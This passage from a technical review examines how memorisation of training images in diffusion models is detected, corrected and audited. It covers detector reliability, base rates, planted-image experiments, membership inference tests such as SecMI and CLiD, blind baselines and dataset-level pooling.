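Both detectors separate template and matching copies perfectly, so most of the differences between published AUCs may come from prompts with doubtful labels. But both give high scores to most of the 181 prompts that produced no copy. Some of these prompts may produce copies only occasionally. If a prompt produces a copy on one seed in ten, testing four seeds will miss the copying 66% of the time, and testing 30 seeds will miss it 4% of the time. Other prompts may copy part of an image that the check missed. The detectors may also be responding to something other than memorisation, such as the style of the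 prompts.

Style is a concern because the memorised prompts and the prompts they are compared with come from different sources. The memorised prompts are captions scraped from the web, and Huang and colleagues compared them with 500 prompts drawn from a gallery of AI art, a set of captions written for research, and GPT-4. A detector that only recognised web captions would do well on that test. Length could matter too, since Kim and No found that all the previously reported memorised prompts have fewer than 40 tokens. A fairer comparison would use web captions of similar length and subject that don't produce copies on, say, 30 seeds.

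Doubtful labels also distort tests of corrections. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) found that many listed prompts have low SSCD scores before any correction, especially template prompts and those for Stable Diffusion 2.0. A correction will seem to work on a prompt that wasn't producing a copy anyway. The paper therefore filters out such prompts and warns that not doing so gives "a false sense of safety".

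A detector with a high AUC can also perform poorly at the thresholds people would use. An older curvature measure, which Mahajan and colleagues ran for comparison, had an AUC of 0.906 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.871 on Stable Diffusion 2.1. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 54.7% of the listed prompts for version 1.4 but only 4.0% for version 2.1.

Other researchers can't always reproduce published figures either. When Mahajan and colleagues ran Gwangho Kim and Sungyoon Lee's official code on Stable Diffusion 1.4, they got an AUC of 0.969, compared with the published 0.997. That gap is larger than most of the differences between leading detectors. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.902 for Wen and colleagues' detector at the first step, well below the original 0.960 for one seed. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector flagged 51.8% of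 the listed prompts. Differences in set-up may explain part of the drop, but anyone buying such a detector should expect it to be tested on their own model and prompts.

### When memorised prompts are rare

Test sets usually contain similar numbers of memorised and ordinary prompts. Suppose instead that 1 prompt in 10,000 is memorised, and that a detector catches 99% of memorised prompts with 1% false alarms. Out of a million prompts:

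- 100 are memorised, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 are ordinary, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are right, or about 1 in 100. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are memorised, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

The rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the true rate among users' prompts. As a rough comparison, Webster's 500 prompts came from a search of 20 million, or 1 in 40,000, though the list is incomplete.

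How often a detector's flags are right depends heavily on the share of prompts that are memorised. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, a detector set to a 5% false-positive rate flagged 289 of 500 prompts listed as memorised and 25 of 500 ordinary ones, so 92% of its flags were on listed prompts. If only 1 prompt in 10,000 were memorised, about 1 in 870 of the same detector's flags would be right.

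In the million-prompt example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the flags to be right. The usual tests can't establish a rate that low. With 500 ordinary prompts, the threshold for 1% false alarms depends on the five highest scores. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 ordinary prompts with no false alarms.

A detector with many false alarms can still be a useful first filter. An auditor could generate ten pictures for each of the 10,098 flagged prompts and look for repeats, which takes about 101,000 pictures instead of ten million. Automatically altering every flagged prompt is riskier. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, this lowered an image-preference score by an average of only 0.0065 across 500 ordinary prompts, but the whole loss came from the 25 flagged prompts, whose scores dropped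 by an average of 0.129.

### Error rates for individual images

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, argue that a similarity score above a threshold isn't enough evidence, because nobody knows how often an image that wasn't memorised would score as high. They compare each suspected image with $N$ control images that the model hasn't memorised. If $s_i$ measures how closely the suspected image resembles the pictures generated for it, and $s_{c_j}$ is the same measure for control $j$, then

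$$p_i=\frac{1+\#\{j:\ s_{c_j}\ge s_i\}}{N+1}$$

is small when few controls score as high. A standard procedure then picks a set of images in which, on average, at most 5% are mistakes. Of 61 images from MemBench, the audit confirmed 36, so we would expect no more than about two errors among them. Using the closest generated picture for each image instead of a typical one raised the count to 46, because this also picks up images that the model copies only now and then.

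The controls have to go through the same process as the suspected images. Majhi and Bagchi also tried ranking each image against random pictures, and wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 controls as memorised. A caption about a red sofa produces pictures of red sofas, which resemble the training photograph of a red sofa more than they resemble random pictures.

The new audit also gives different results for corrections. By MemBench's own rule, they roughly halve memorisation in Stable Diffusion. In the audit, random changes to the prompt left a third of the confirmed images detectable, and optimising the encoded prompt left none. The model may still be able to produce the undetected copies under other conditions.

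### Whether a silenced image is gone

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether memorised images are removed by two methods that switch off small parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4, including one from Hintersdorf and colleagues that silences a few neurons. They replaced the captions with encoded inputs found by an automated search. After the neurons were silenced, the original captions still reproduced 20% of the memorised images, while the new inputs reproduced 99%. The images were still in the model, and silencing the neurons had mainly stopped the captions from triggering them.

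Such a search might be able to force any picture out of the model. When Kowalczuk and colleagues ran it on images that weren't memorised, none reached their SSCD threshold of 0.7, but the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.48, just below the threshold of 0.5 that other studies use. A much longer search can also reproduce images the model hasn't memorised. The evidence for memorisation is therefore how easily the search recovers an image, and the result depends on where the search stops.

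Kowalczuk and colleagues also question whether memorisation sits in a few places. Activity in the network varied about as much between inputs that produced the same image as between inputs that produced different images. This is partly expected in layers that process the text directly, since different inputs must produce different activity there, but the rest of the network showed a similar pattern. The two silencing methods also picked out different parts of the network. Adjusting all of the model's weights worked much better and left only 2% of the images recoverable.

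A detector that starts from a caption tests only one way of producing an image. If its score falls after a correction, the caption may no longer produce the image while other inputs still do. The inputs in this study need not correspond to any words a user could type, so such a correction may be adequate for a service that accepts only text. It is much weaker protection when people can download the weights.

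### How the text encoder contributes

Kim and No traced much of the memorisation in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to an accident in how it encodes prompts. The CLIP text encoder always produces 77 vectors: one for the start of the prompt, one for each token, one for the end, and the rest for padding. CLIP's training directly optimises only the end vector, which summarises the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads prompts by repeating the end marker, so a short prompt produces dozens of near-copies of that summary.

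The test used 458 prompts that each reliably reproduce one training image. Blanking out the vectors for the words left pictures that still resembled the originals, with an average SSCD similarity of 0.42. Keeping the word vectors and blanking out those for the end and padding tokens reduced the average to 0.04. Replacing the padding with exclamation marks and blanking out the end vector largely prevented the copies without lowering image quality.

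This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that changing one or two trigger words can stop a copy, because the encoder passes information from the words into the end vector. Changing a trigger word before encoding changes that information, but removing the word's own vector afterwards leaves it in place. An auditor who wants to know which words are responsible should therefore edit the prompt and encode it again.

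Kim and No also note that exact copies are much less common in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which doesn't repeat the end marker. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because removing duplicates from Stable Diffusion 2's training data could also have reduced copying. The experiments within version 1.4 are more convincing.

This result means that a detector's score can depend on prompt length and on how the software pads the prompt, even when the weights are the same. It also means that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a poor stand-in for models with other text encoders, although Kowalczuk and colleagues say it is the only model with a comprehensive public list of memorised prompts.

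### Planting known images in the training data

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by training a model themselves. In Mahajan and colleagues' face model, the planted watermark appeared in about 4.5% of 12,000 generated faces, less than half its share of the training photographs, so they could test the detector on individual pictures with known watermarks. They left out borderline pictures that had a faint match to the watermark or a moderate resemblance to a duplicated photograph, so the test was easier than real use.

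Majhi and Bagchi trained a small diffusion model on sets of different sizes. With 200 training pictures, it produced 401 copies in 500 attempts. With 1,000 it produced two, and with 2,000 or more it produced none. They also collected 24 generators that copy essentially nothing. A common statistic, the share of generated pictures whose nearest real picture is in the training set, wrongly suggested copying in seven of them, because a model's pictures can resemble its training images more than other real pictures without reproducing any. A count restricted to near-duplicates flagged none of the 24.

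Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, planted artificial marks in medical scans. One classifier detects the mark in generated images, and another checks whether the image shows the original patient. A model that reproduces the mark on a new patient has generalised, while one that reproduces the mark and the patient together has memorised the scan. If the mark never appears, the model has forgotten it.

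The main experiment used models trained on 38,493 chest X-rays, with the marks attached either to unusual inputs, such as a distinctive report, or to common ones. The table gives the results for a mark that appeared in 20 training images. A model that reproduced this mark at the same rate as in the training data would have generated about 200 marked images in each test.

| Input to the model | Unusual input: marked images | Of these, original patient | Common input: marked images | Of these, original patient |
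|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text report | 195 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic class | 38 | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| Image features | 57 | 57 | 21 | 15 |
| Outline of the lungs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An unusual report leads the model to reproduce the one scan paired with it, but the model doesn't reproduce a mark paired with a common report. No model reproduced a mark that occurred only once, whatever the input. The zero for unusual lung outlines is uninformative because that model failed to generate proper images from them. The models also differ in design, so the table doesn't show that text is inherently riskier than the other inputs.

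When generating enough images would take too long, Dombrowski and Kainz use the noise-and-denoise test on a marked training scan. They run it 16 times at each noise level and record the highest level, $t'$, at which at least one result still shows the mark and the patient. This criterion is easy to meet, because if each attempt had a 5% chance of returning the scan, at least one of the 16 would succeed 56% of the time.

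The indicator doesn't track copying very closely. A model trained on 875 X-rays reproduced the marked scan 47 times in 30,000 images and had a $t'$ of 0.75. A model trained on 1,750 X-rays reproduced it only five times, but its $t'$ was higher, at 0.86. Dombrowski and Kainz explain that $t'$ measures a model's capacity to reproduce a scan, which the model may rarely do in ordinary sampling. They also warn that a low value can't rule out memorisation.

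The "fairness" in the study's title means that rare features survive in the generated images, and the study doesn't compare memorisation between patient groups. One set of marks used patches from patients of the opposite sex, but only as another kind of mark. To compare two groups, researchers would have to plant the same number of duplicates in each, with equally unusual reports, and check that the identity classifier works equally well for both. Detecting a difference between copying rates of 5% and 10% would take about 430 planted scans per group.

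### De-identification marks in X-ray reports

*The Devil is in the Prompts* (Dutt, 2025) applied a memorisation detector to RadEdit, an existing chest X-ray model. The hospital reports in RadEdit's training data have a row of underscores wherever someone removed a patient's details. Dutt scored every unique report with Wen and colleagues' measure, labelled the top 1% as memorised, and found that the underscores contributed more to those reports' scores than any other token.

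This is a warning sign, but it doesn't establish that the underscores cause memorisation. A rule that labels the top 1% as memorised will flag some reports in any model. Dutt showed that some of these reports give similar pictures on every seed, but chest X-rays look alike anyway, and Dutt didn't match the pictures to training scans. The average distance between 50 images from one report was 0.38, but it is hard to say whether that is low without a figure for ordinary reports.

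Removing the underscores raised the distance only to 0.42. Dutt concludes that the problem has to be addressed in training. Alternatively, the underscores may not be the main cause. They appear in 21,373 different reports, so they can't identify a single scan, but they often occur in reports detailed enough to identify one. Training two models on the same scans, one with the underscores and one with varied replacements, would distinguish between these explanations.

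### From small models to web-scale ones

Planted images let researchers count the copies a detector misses, which lists of known prompts don't. It is much less clear how the results carry over to a model trained on billions of images. Twenty marked scans are about 0.05% of 38,493, and the same share of two billion web images would be roughly a million copies. If the number of repetitions matters, the medical result may apply to images that occur 20 times on the web, but if the share matters, it applies to almost none. Web duplicates also differ in cropping and captions, while planted ones are usually identical.

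Fine-tuning a large model to memorise chosen images takes less compute than training one from scratch. Earlier tests of corrections used this method, but Hong and colleagues doubt that the results apply to images a model memorised during its original training.

The alternative is to sample prompts that a detector has cleared and check the resulting pictures for copies. Suppose an auditor generates several pictures for each of 30,000 cleared prompts and finds no copies. The auditor can then be 95% confident that at most about 1 cleared prompt in 10,000 is memorised. But if the detector correctly flags about 1 prompt in 10,000, it could still miss half of all the memorised prompts. To show that it catches at least 90% of them, the auditor would need to check about 270,000 cleared prompts and find no copies.

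## Testing whether a given image was in the training data

A membership test looks for small signs that a model trained on a given image, which can exist even if the model never reproduces that image. These tests work well on small models that trained on each image hundreds of times. On Stable Diffusion, most barely beat guessing when the training images and the unseen images are of the same kind.

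### Noising an image and measuring what comes back

Training reduces a model's prediction error on its training images, so the model should put more probability very close to a training image than very close to an unseen one. Li and Chen apply their critical-window theory to this difference by treating pictures almost identical to the candidate image as one group and everything else the model can generate as another. It takes more noise to merge the two groups when the candidate is a training image. If the noise added is between the amounts needed to merge the groups for an unseen image and for a training image, denoising should therefore return a training image nearly unchanged but turn an unseen image into a different picture.

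Their test, NoiseDenoise, makes $N$ noisy copies of the candidate $x$, denoises each one to get $\tilde x^{(i)}$, and averages the distances:

$$\mathcal M(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\tilde x^{(i)}-x\|_2$$

A score below a chosen threshold counts as a sign of membership.

Li and Chen tried this on a small model that Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023) had trained for *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?* on half of the CIFAR-10 images. They took 1,000 of these training images and 1,000 from the unseen half, made ten copies of each, and noised the copies for 50 of 100 steps. They compared the results with those of two versions of SecMI, the test that Duan and colleagues had developed.

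| Test | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseDenoise | 0.664 | 2.3% | 14.0% |
| SecMI with a threshold | 0.885 | 7.3% | 34.4% |
| SecMI with a trained network | 0.913 | 24.5% | 60.9% |

NoiseDenoise did worst, but Li and Chen suggest that it could complement SecMI. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 23 training images, 11 of which SecMI missed. This is weak support for combining them, because adding NoiseDenoise to SecMI could also add 10 false alarms among the 1,000 unseen images, so about half of the extra flags might be wrong. At a 5% rate, NoiseDenoise caught 140 training images, 21 of which SecMI missed, but flagging 5% of all images at random would have caught as many as 20 that SecMI missed.

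An auditor willing to accept more false alarms would do better to loosen SecMI's threshold. With its false-alarm rate raised from 1% to 5%, the trained network identified 364 more training images and produced 40 more false alarms.

### Comparing predictions at neighbouring noise levels

NoiseDenoise depends on random draws, which blur a small difference between images. SecMI avoids them by using DDIM, the deterministic sampler, in both directions. It first runs DDIM backwards from the candidate image to noise level $t$, which gives a state $\tilde x_t$. It then takes one more step towards noise, written $\phi$, and one step back, written $\psi$, and measures how far it lands from where it started:

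$$\tilde\ell_t=\big\|\psi(\phi(\tilde x_t))-\tilde x_t\big\|^2$$

If the network predicts the same noise before and after the extra step, the two steps cancel and the error is zero. SecMI therefore measures how much the noise prediction changes between neighbouring noise levels. Duan and colleagues prove that this error approaches the usual prediction error as the network approaches perfect training. They expect the error to be smaller for training images, and their experiments found that it was. The simple version of SecMI compares the error at one step with a threshold. The other version feeds errors from several steps to a small neural network, which the auditor must train on images already known to be in or out of the training data.

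*Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (Li, Chen and Fan, 2025) extends the comparison to five noise predictions from nearby steps and uses their average distance from each other as the score. On CIFAR-10 this method reached an AUC of 0.957, compared with 0.881 for SecMI. It took five network evaluations per image, and SecMI took 12. NoiseDenoise, with ten copies and 50 denoising steps, takes 500.

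### Why the late steps carry the signal

Li, Chen and Fan also measured how the amount of noise affects their test. They work in the last tenth of the denoising run, where the image is nearly clean, and scale the usual noise down further:

| Noise, as a share of the usual amount | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.944 | 16.2% |
| 10% | 0.957 | 30.1% |
| 20% | 0.945 | 24.8% |
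| 50% | 0.903 | 7.7% |
| 100% | 0.806 | 4.1% |

With a lot of noise, the network's best prediction averages over many possible images, so one training image hardly affects it. With almost no noise, the input already shows the picture, and the network can return it even if that picture wasn't in the training data. At intermediate noise levels, the network has to restore fine detail, and having trained on that exact image helps. The collapse transition described by Biroli and colleagues also comes late in denoising, which is consistent with this.

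A membership test can use the late denoising steps because it starts with the image itself. Detectors that start from a memorised prompt rely on a signal in the early steps.

The usual prediction error also seems to work best at low noise. Carlini and colleagues found the strongest signal at step 100 of 1,000, counted from the finished image, where the image keeps about 95% of its strength. NoiseDenoise ran at a much higher noise level. If its 100 steps were evenly spaced on the standard schedule, the images kept only about 28% of their strength, which may partly explain its poor result. Repeating the CIFAR-10 test at several noise levels would show how much of the poor result is due to noise level.

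However, Li, Chen and Fan give the network an input with less noise than usual but still specify the usual noise level, so some of the improvement in the table may come from this mismatch rather than from the lower noise.

### Using the caption

The conditional likelihood discrepancy, or CLiD, which *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research, lists among the main membership tests, makes use of the image's caption. It assumes that a text-to-image model overfits the link between a training image and its caption more than it overfits the image alone. The test therefore compares how probable the image is with the caption and without it. Exact probabilities are expensive to compute, but the prediction error can stand in for them. In its simplest form, with $c$ for the caption and $\emptyset$ for an empty prompt, the score is

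$$\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\emptyset)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\|^2\Big]$$

A large value means that the caption helps the network a lot, which suggests that the image was in the training data. Some images are harder to denoise than others, and the subtraction cancels out much of this difference. A crowded street, for example, gives a high error with or without its caption.

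The score will also be high for an unseen image with an unusually informative caption. Computing the score requires the caption used in training, which the owner of a photograph may not have if a website wrote a different one.

### Using the starting noise

SecMI and CLiD both need the network's intermediate predictions. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, first released in January, need only a service that lets the user choose the starting noise and returns a finished image. Their target is a model that somebody has fine-tuned from a public one, and the test has two stages:

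1. Run DDIM backwards on the candidate image with the public model, to obtain a starting noise that encodes the image.
2. Give that noise and the caption to the fine-tuned model, and measure how far the result is from the candidate.

Lian and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four small collections and held back a similar number of images from each. On COCO, a research collection of captioned everyday photographs, the encoded noise reduced the average distance between the results and the training images from 0.40 to 0.25. For the held-back images, the distance rose from 0.50 to 0.54. The test reached an AUC of 0.905 on COCO and 0.846 on average, about the same as SecMI's 0.843. With ordinary random noise, the AUC on COCO was only 0.622.

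The starting-noise test was also less affected than SecMI by a training method designed to limit memorisation. That defence cut SecMI's AUC on COCO from 0.894 to 0.521, but the starting-noise test's AUC fell only from 0.911 to 0.877. Using captions written by a captioning model instead had a larger effect, lowering the starting-noise test's AUC on COCO to 0.635.

Lian and colleagues attribute their result to the 7% of the image's strength that remains at the noisiest step of Stable Diffusion's schedule. They argue that the model learns to use this remnant, and so links each training image to a starting noise. But the noise produced by running DDIM backwards holds much more information about the image than that, since the public model can nearly rebuild the image from it. The fine-tuned model may simply have kept this ability for its training images and lost some of it for others. Rectified-flow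 models could separate these explanations because they leave no such remnant, so if the test worked equally well on them, the remnant couldn't be the cause.

All these experiments used models fine-tuned on at most 2,500 images. The results are relevant to an artist who suspects that someone has fine-tuned a model on their portfolio, but they don't show that the test would work for one image among the billions in a large model's original training data.

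### When the two sets of images differ

To test a method on Stable Diffusion itself, researchers need images that the model trained on and images that it didn't. Training images are easy to find, because the early versions trained on LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. It is harder to find suitable images that the model didn't train on, because nobody set aside a random part of LAION before training.

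Li, Chen and Fan tested 1,000 training images from LAION against 1,000 unseen images from COCO. Their test had an AUC of 0.652 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.661 on version 1.5. But if LAION has more simple pictures than COCO, such as products on a white background, the network will denoise LAION images with a lower prediction error even if it trained on none of them. The test could then separate the two collections without detecting whether an image was in the training data.

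*Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) shows that the two collections are easy to tell apart without running Stable Diffusion. Liang and You trained an ordinary image classifier on examples from each. On new images, it correctly identified 90.0% of the LAION pictures and mistook 11.6% of the COCO pictures for LAION. Using only its yes-or-no answers, these rates give an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.66 for the membership test.

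This means Li, Chen and Fan's result can't establish that they detected membership, though they may have. They also found that a plain test of prediction error identified 23.7% of the LAION images at a 1% false alarm rate, which they attribute to overfitting. Liang and You got a similar 28.9% for SecMI when the unseen images came from COCO, but only 1.3% when those images also came from LAION, close to the 1% expected from guessing.

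### Blind baselines

A blind baseline is a classifier that uses the images but not the model. If a membership test can't beat it, the test may only be detecting which collection an image came from.

The problem also affects collections designed for testing vision-language models. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, tested these collections with blind baselines built from simple features such as textures and local edges. On one set of Flickr photographs, the baseline had an AUC of 0.991, compared with 0.942 for the best published membership test. On another collection, where the unseen images came from DALL-E, the baseline had 0.999, compared with 0.840. LAION-mi, which was built for Stable Diffusion, was the only image benchmark in their comparison that mostly passed. The blind baseline identified 1.1% of its training images at a 1% false alarm rate.

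A blind baseline's failure is reassuring but not conclusive, because the baseline can miss differences that its features don't capture. For example, a baseline that uses only the images can't detect a difference between captions. A fair comparison therefore needs a blind baseline that has access to everything the membership test uses except the model.

### Building a fair comparison

*Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2023) introduces the LAION-mi dataset. Its training images come from the part of LAION used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its unseen images come from another part, which the model's developers left out and whose captions were originally in languages other than English.

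Because the same picture can appear in both the training and unseen sets, Dubiński and colleagues searched for near-copies and discarded about 75% of the candidate unseen images. They checked 300 of the rest and found no duplicates. The unseen images also had machine-translated captions, which a simple classifier could tell from the original English captions with 90% accuracy. They therefore trained a series of such classifiers and kept only training images whose captions every classifier misclassified as translated. After three rounds, a new classifier did little better than guessing.

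They then ran the same tests on the original model and on a copy fine-tuned on 633 Pokémon pictures:

| Test | LAION-mi, original model | Pokémon, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error at low noise | 1.9% | 80.9% |
| Mismatched noise levels | 2.5% | 97.3% |
| Partial denoising, compared with the original latent | 2.4% | 99.5% |
| Generating from the caption and comparing pixels | 0.35% | 12.0% |

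The figures are the percentages of training images each test catches when it wrongly flags 1% of unseen images. A test that catches nearly every training image in the fine-tuned model catches about 2.5% in the original, compared with 1% for random guessing. The differences between the first three tests on LAION-mi are too small to rank them, since each result varied by about 0.6 percentage points across random subsets of 500 training and 500 unseen images. Some subsets gave much better results than others, so testing on only one could make a weak method look promising.

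Some images that LAION-mi lists as training data may never have reached the model, because LAION distributes links instead of pictures, and about 10% of the links were dead when Dubiński and colleagues tried them. This would lower the measured detection rates a little, but it can't account for the fall from 99.5% to 2.4%.

Liang and You extended this approach in a benchmark called CopyMark, which covers several large models. They also chose each threshold on one set of images and applied it to another, as an auditor would have to. The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for different sets of unseen images. PIA is another test based on noise predictions. The last row gives the AUC implied by the blind classifier's yes-or-no answers on new images.

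| Test | Unseen images from COCO: AUC | Unseen images from LAION: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 0.699 | 0.523 |
| PIA | 0.762 | 0.535 |
| Blind classifier | 0.892 | 0.533 |

The cleanest comparison in CopyMark uses Kohaku-XL, which its developers fine-tuned for one pass over 5.2 million comic images from a larger collection. Liang and You could draw both training and unseen images at random from that collection, so they didn't need to match the two sets. SecMI and PIA had AUCs of 0.501 and 0.505.

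Much of the contrast with CIFAR-10 probably comes from how many times the models trained on each image. According to Liang and You, small models in earlier studies trained on each image at least 300 times, while the large models in CopyMark did so about once. One pass changes the prediction error for an image very little, and random noise in measuring that error can easily hide the change.

Tests that use the model's gradients were a partial exception. On new images from LAION, one of them identified 70% of the training images with 27% false alarms, clearly better than the blind classifier, which identified 46% with 39% false alarms. The weights may therefore contain some evidence that prediction errors miss. But gradients can also depend on captions, and the blind classifier was given only the images. On the random split of comics, the same test identified 57% with 42% false alarms, compared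 with 42% and 31% for the blind classifier. This is hardly an improvement, and the test produces too many false alarms for an auditor to base an accusation on it.

### A test that needs only finished images

The best recent result on LAION-mi comes from a method that doesn't use the denoising steps. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (May 2026), Qi, Wang and colleagues change the caption instead of the image. They reason that training on an image teaches the model to associate it with a range of similar captions. If so, the model should still produce something close to a training image when its caption is changed slightly, while the results for an unseen image should become less like it.

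A language model rewrites the caption by changing its wording, its style or some of its content. The image model generates ten pictures from each version. The test then compares the closest matches with those from the original caption.

On Stable Diffusion 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, the AUC was about 0.66. In the same experiment, SecMI scored between 0.52 and 0.55, and CLiD between 0.49 and 0.54. Qi and colleagues note that CLiD's own evaluation used unseen images from COCO, which may explain why it seemed stronger there.

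An AUC of 0.66 is still low for deciding whether a particular image was in the training data. On version 1.4, the test identified 15.8% of the training images while wrongly flagging 5% of the other images. If half of the images an auditor tested were training images, about three in four flags would be correct, but this would fall to about one in four if only one in ten were training images.

Because this method works through captions, any remaining difference between the two sets of captions in LAION-mi could help it. Dubiński and colleagues' matching greatly reduced that difference but didn't eliminate it. Qi and colleagues also tried the test with captions written by a captioning model, which would have no traces of translation, and it performed only slightly worse. Translated captions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

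Qi and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 is less convincing. The supposed training images came from LAION, and the unseen ones were Flickr photographs from 2025 onwards. The new method had an AUC of 0.669, and SecMI had 0.347. A test that detects nothing should score about 0.5, so SecMI's low score means that the unseen images were consistently easier for the model to denoise. Reversing SecMI's answers would give an AUC of 0.653, almost as good as the new method. The two sets probably still differ in some way unrelated to membership, even though the researchers had filtered them to look alike and a classifier could barely separate them.

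They used the same photographs to test DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, and again report that their method beat an earlier one. The developers of these models haven't published lists of their training images, so the labels for which photographs were in the training data are assumptions.

### Pooling evidence over a collection

A photographer or picture agency usually wants to know whether a developer used its collection, and doesn't need an answer for each image. Dataset inference answers this by pooling weak evidence from many images. Copyrighted data identification (CDI), which Dubiński and others introduced in 2025, applies the idea to diffusion models. The owner computes membership scores for the published collection and for similar images that have never been public, then tests statistically whether the two sets of scores differ.

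Averaging helps because random variation shrinks as the number of images grows, while a consistent difference stays the same. Suppose the scores in both sets follow bell curves with the same spread, and the images are independent. The number of images needed in each set for an AUC of 0.95 between whole sets is then

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645}{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}_1)}\right)^2$$

where $\mathrm{AUC}_1$ is the AUC for single images and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A test with a single-image AUC of 0.66 needs about 16 images. SecMI's 0.523 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would need about 800, which is still feasible for an agency. Qi and colleagues tried pooling on LAION-mi and reached an AUC above 0.95 with sets of 30 images.

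But pooling makes any consistent difference between the sets easier to detect, whatever its cause. If the published photographs are slightly easier to denoise than the unpublished ones, comparing 800 of each can give a very small p-value even for a model that trained on neither. The p-value measures how surprising the difference would be if both sets of scores came from the same distribution. A small one is evidence of training only if membership is the only consistent difference between the sets.

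Unpublished images that meet this condition are hard to find. A photographer's rejected shots differ from the published ones in whatever led to their rejection, and newer work may show different subjects or be taken with a different camera. The safest approach is to hold back a random part of a collection before publishing the rest, but few owners will probably have done this.

The scores are also unlikely to be independent, because photographs from one shoot resemble each other. If the scores of any two images in a set of 30 have a correlation of 0.1, the set is only as informative as about eight independent images. The calculation also assumes that the developer used the whole collection. If the developer used only half, the average difference is halved and the owner needs four times as many images.

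An owner can check for a misleading difference between the two sets by running the same test on a model released before the collection was published. That model can't have trained on either set, so a small p-value would show that the sets differ for some other reason.
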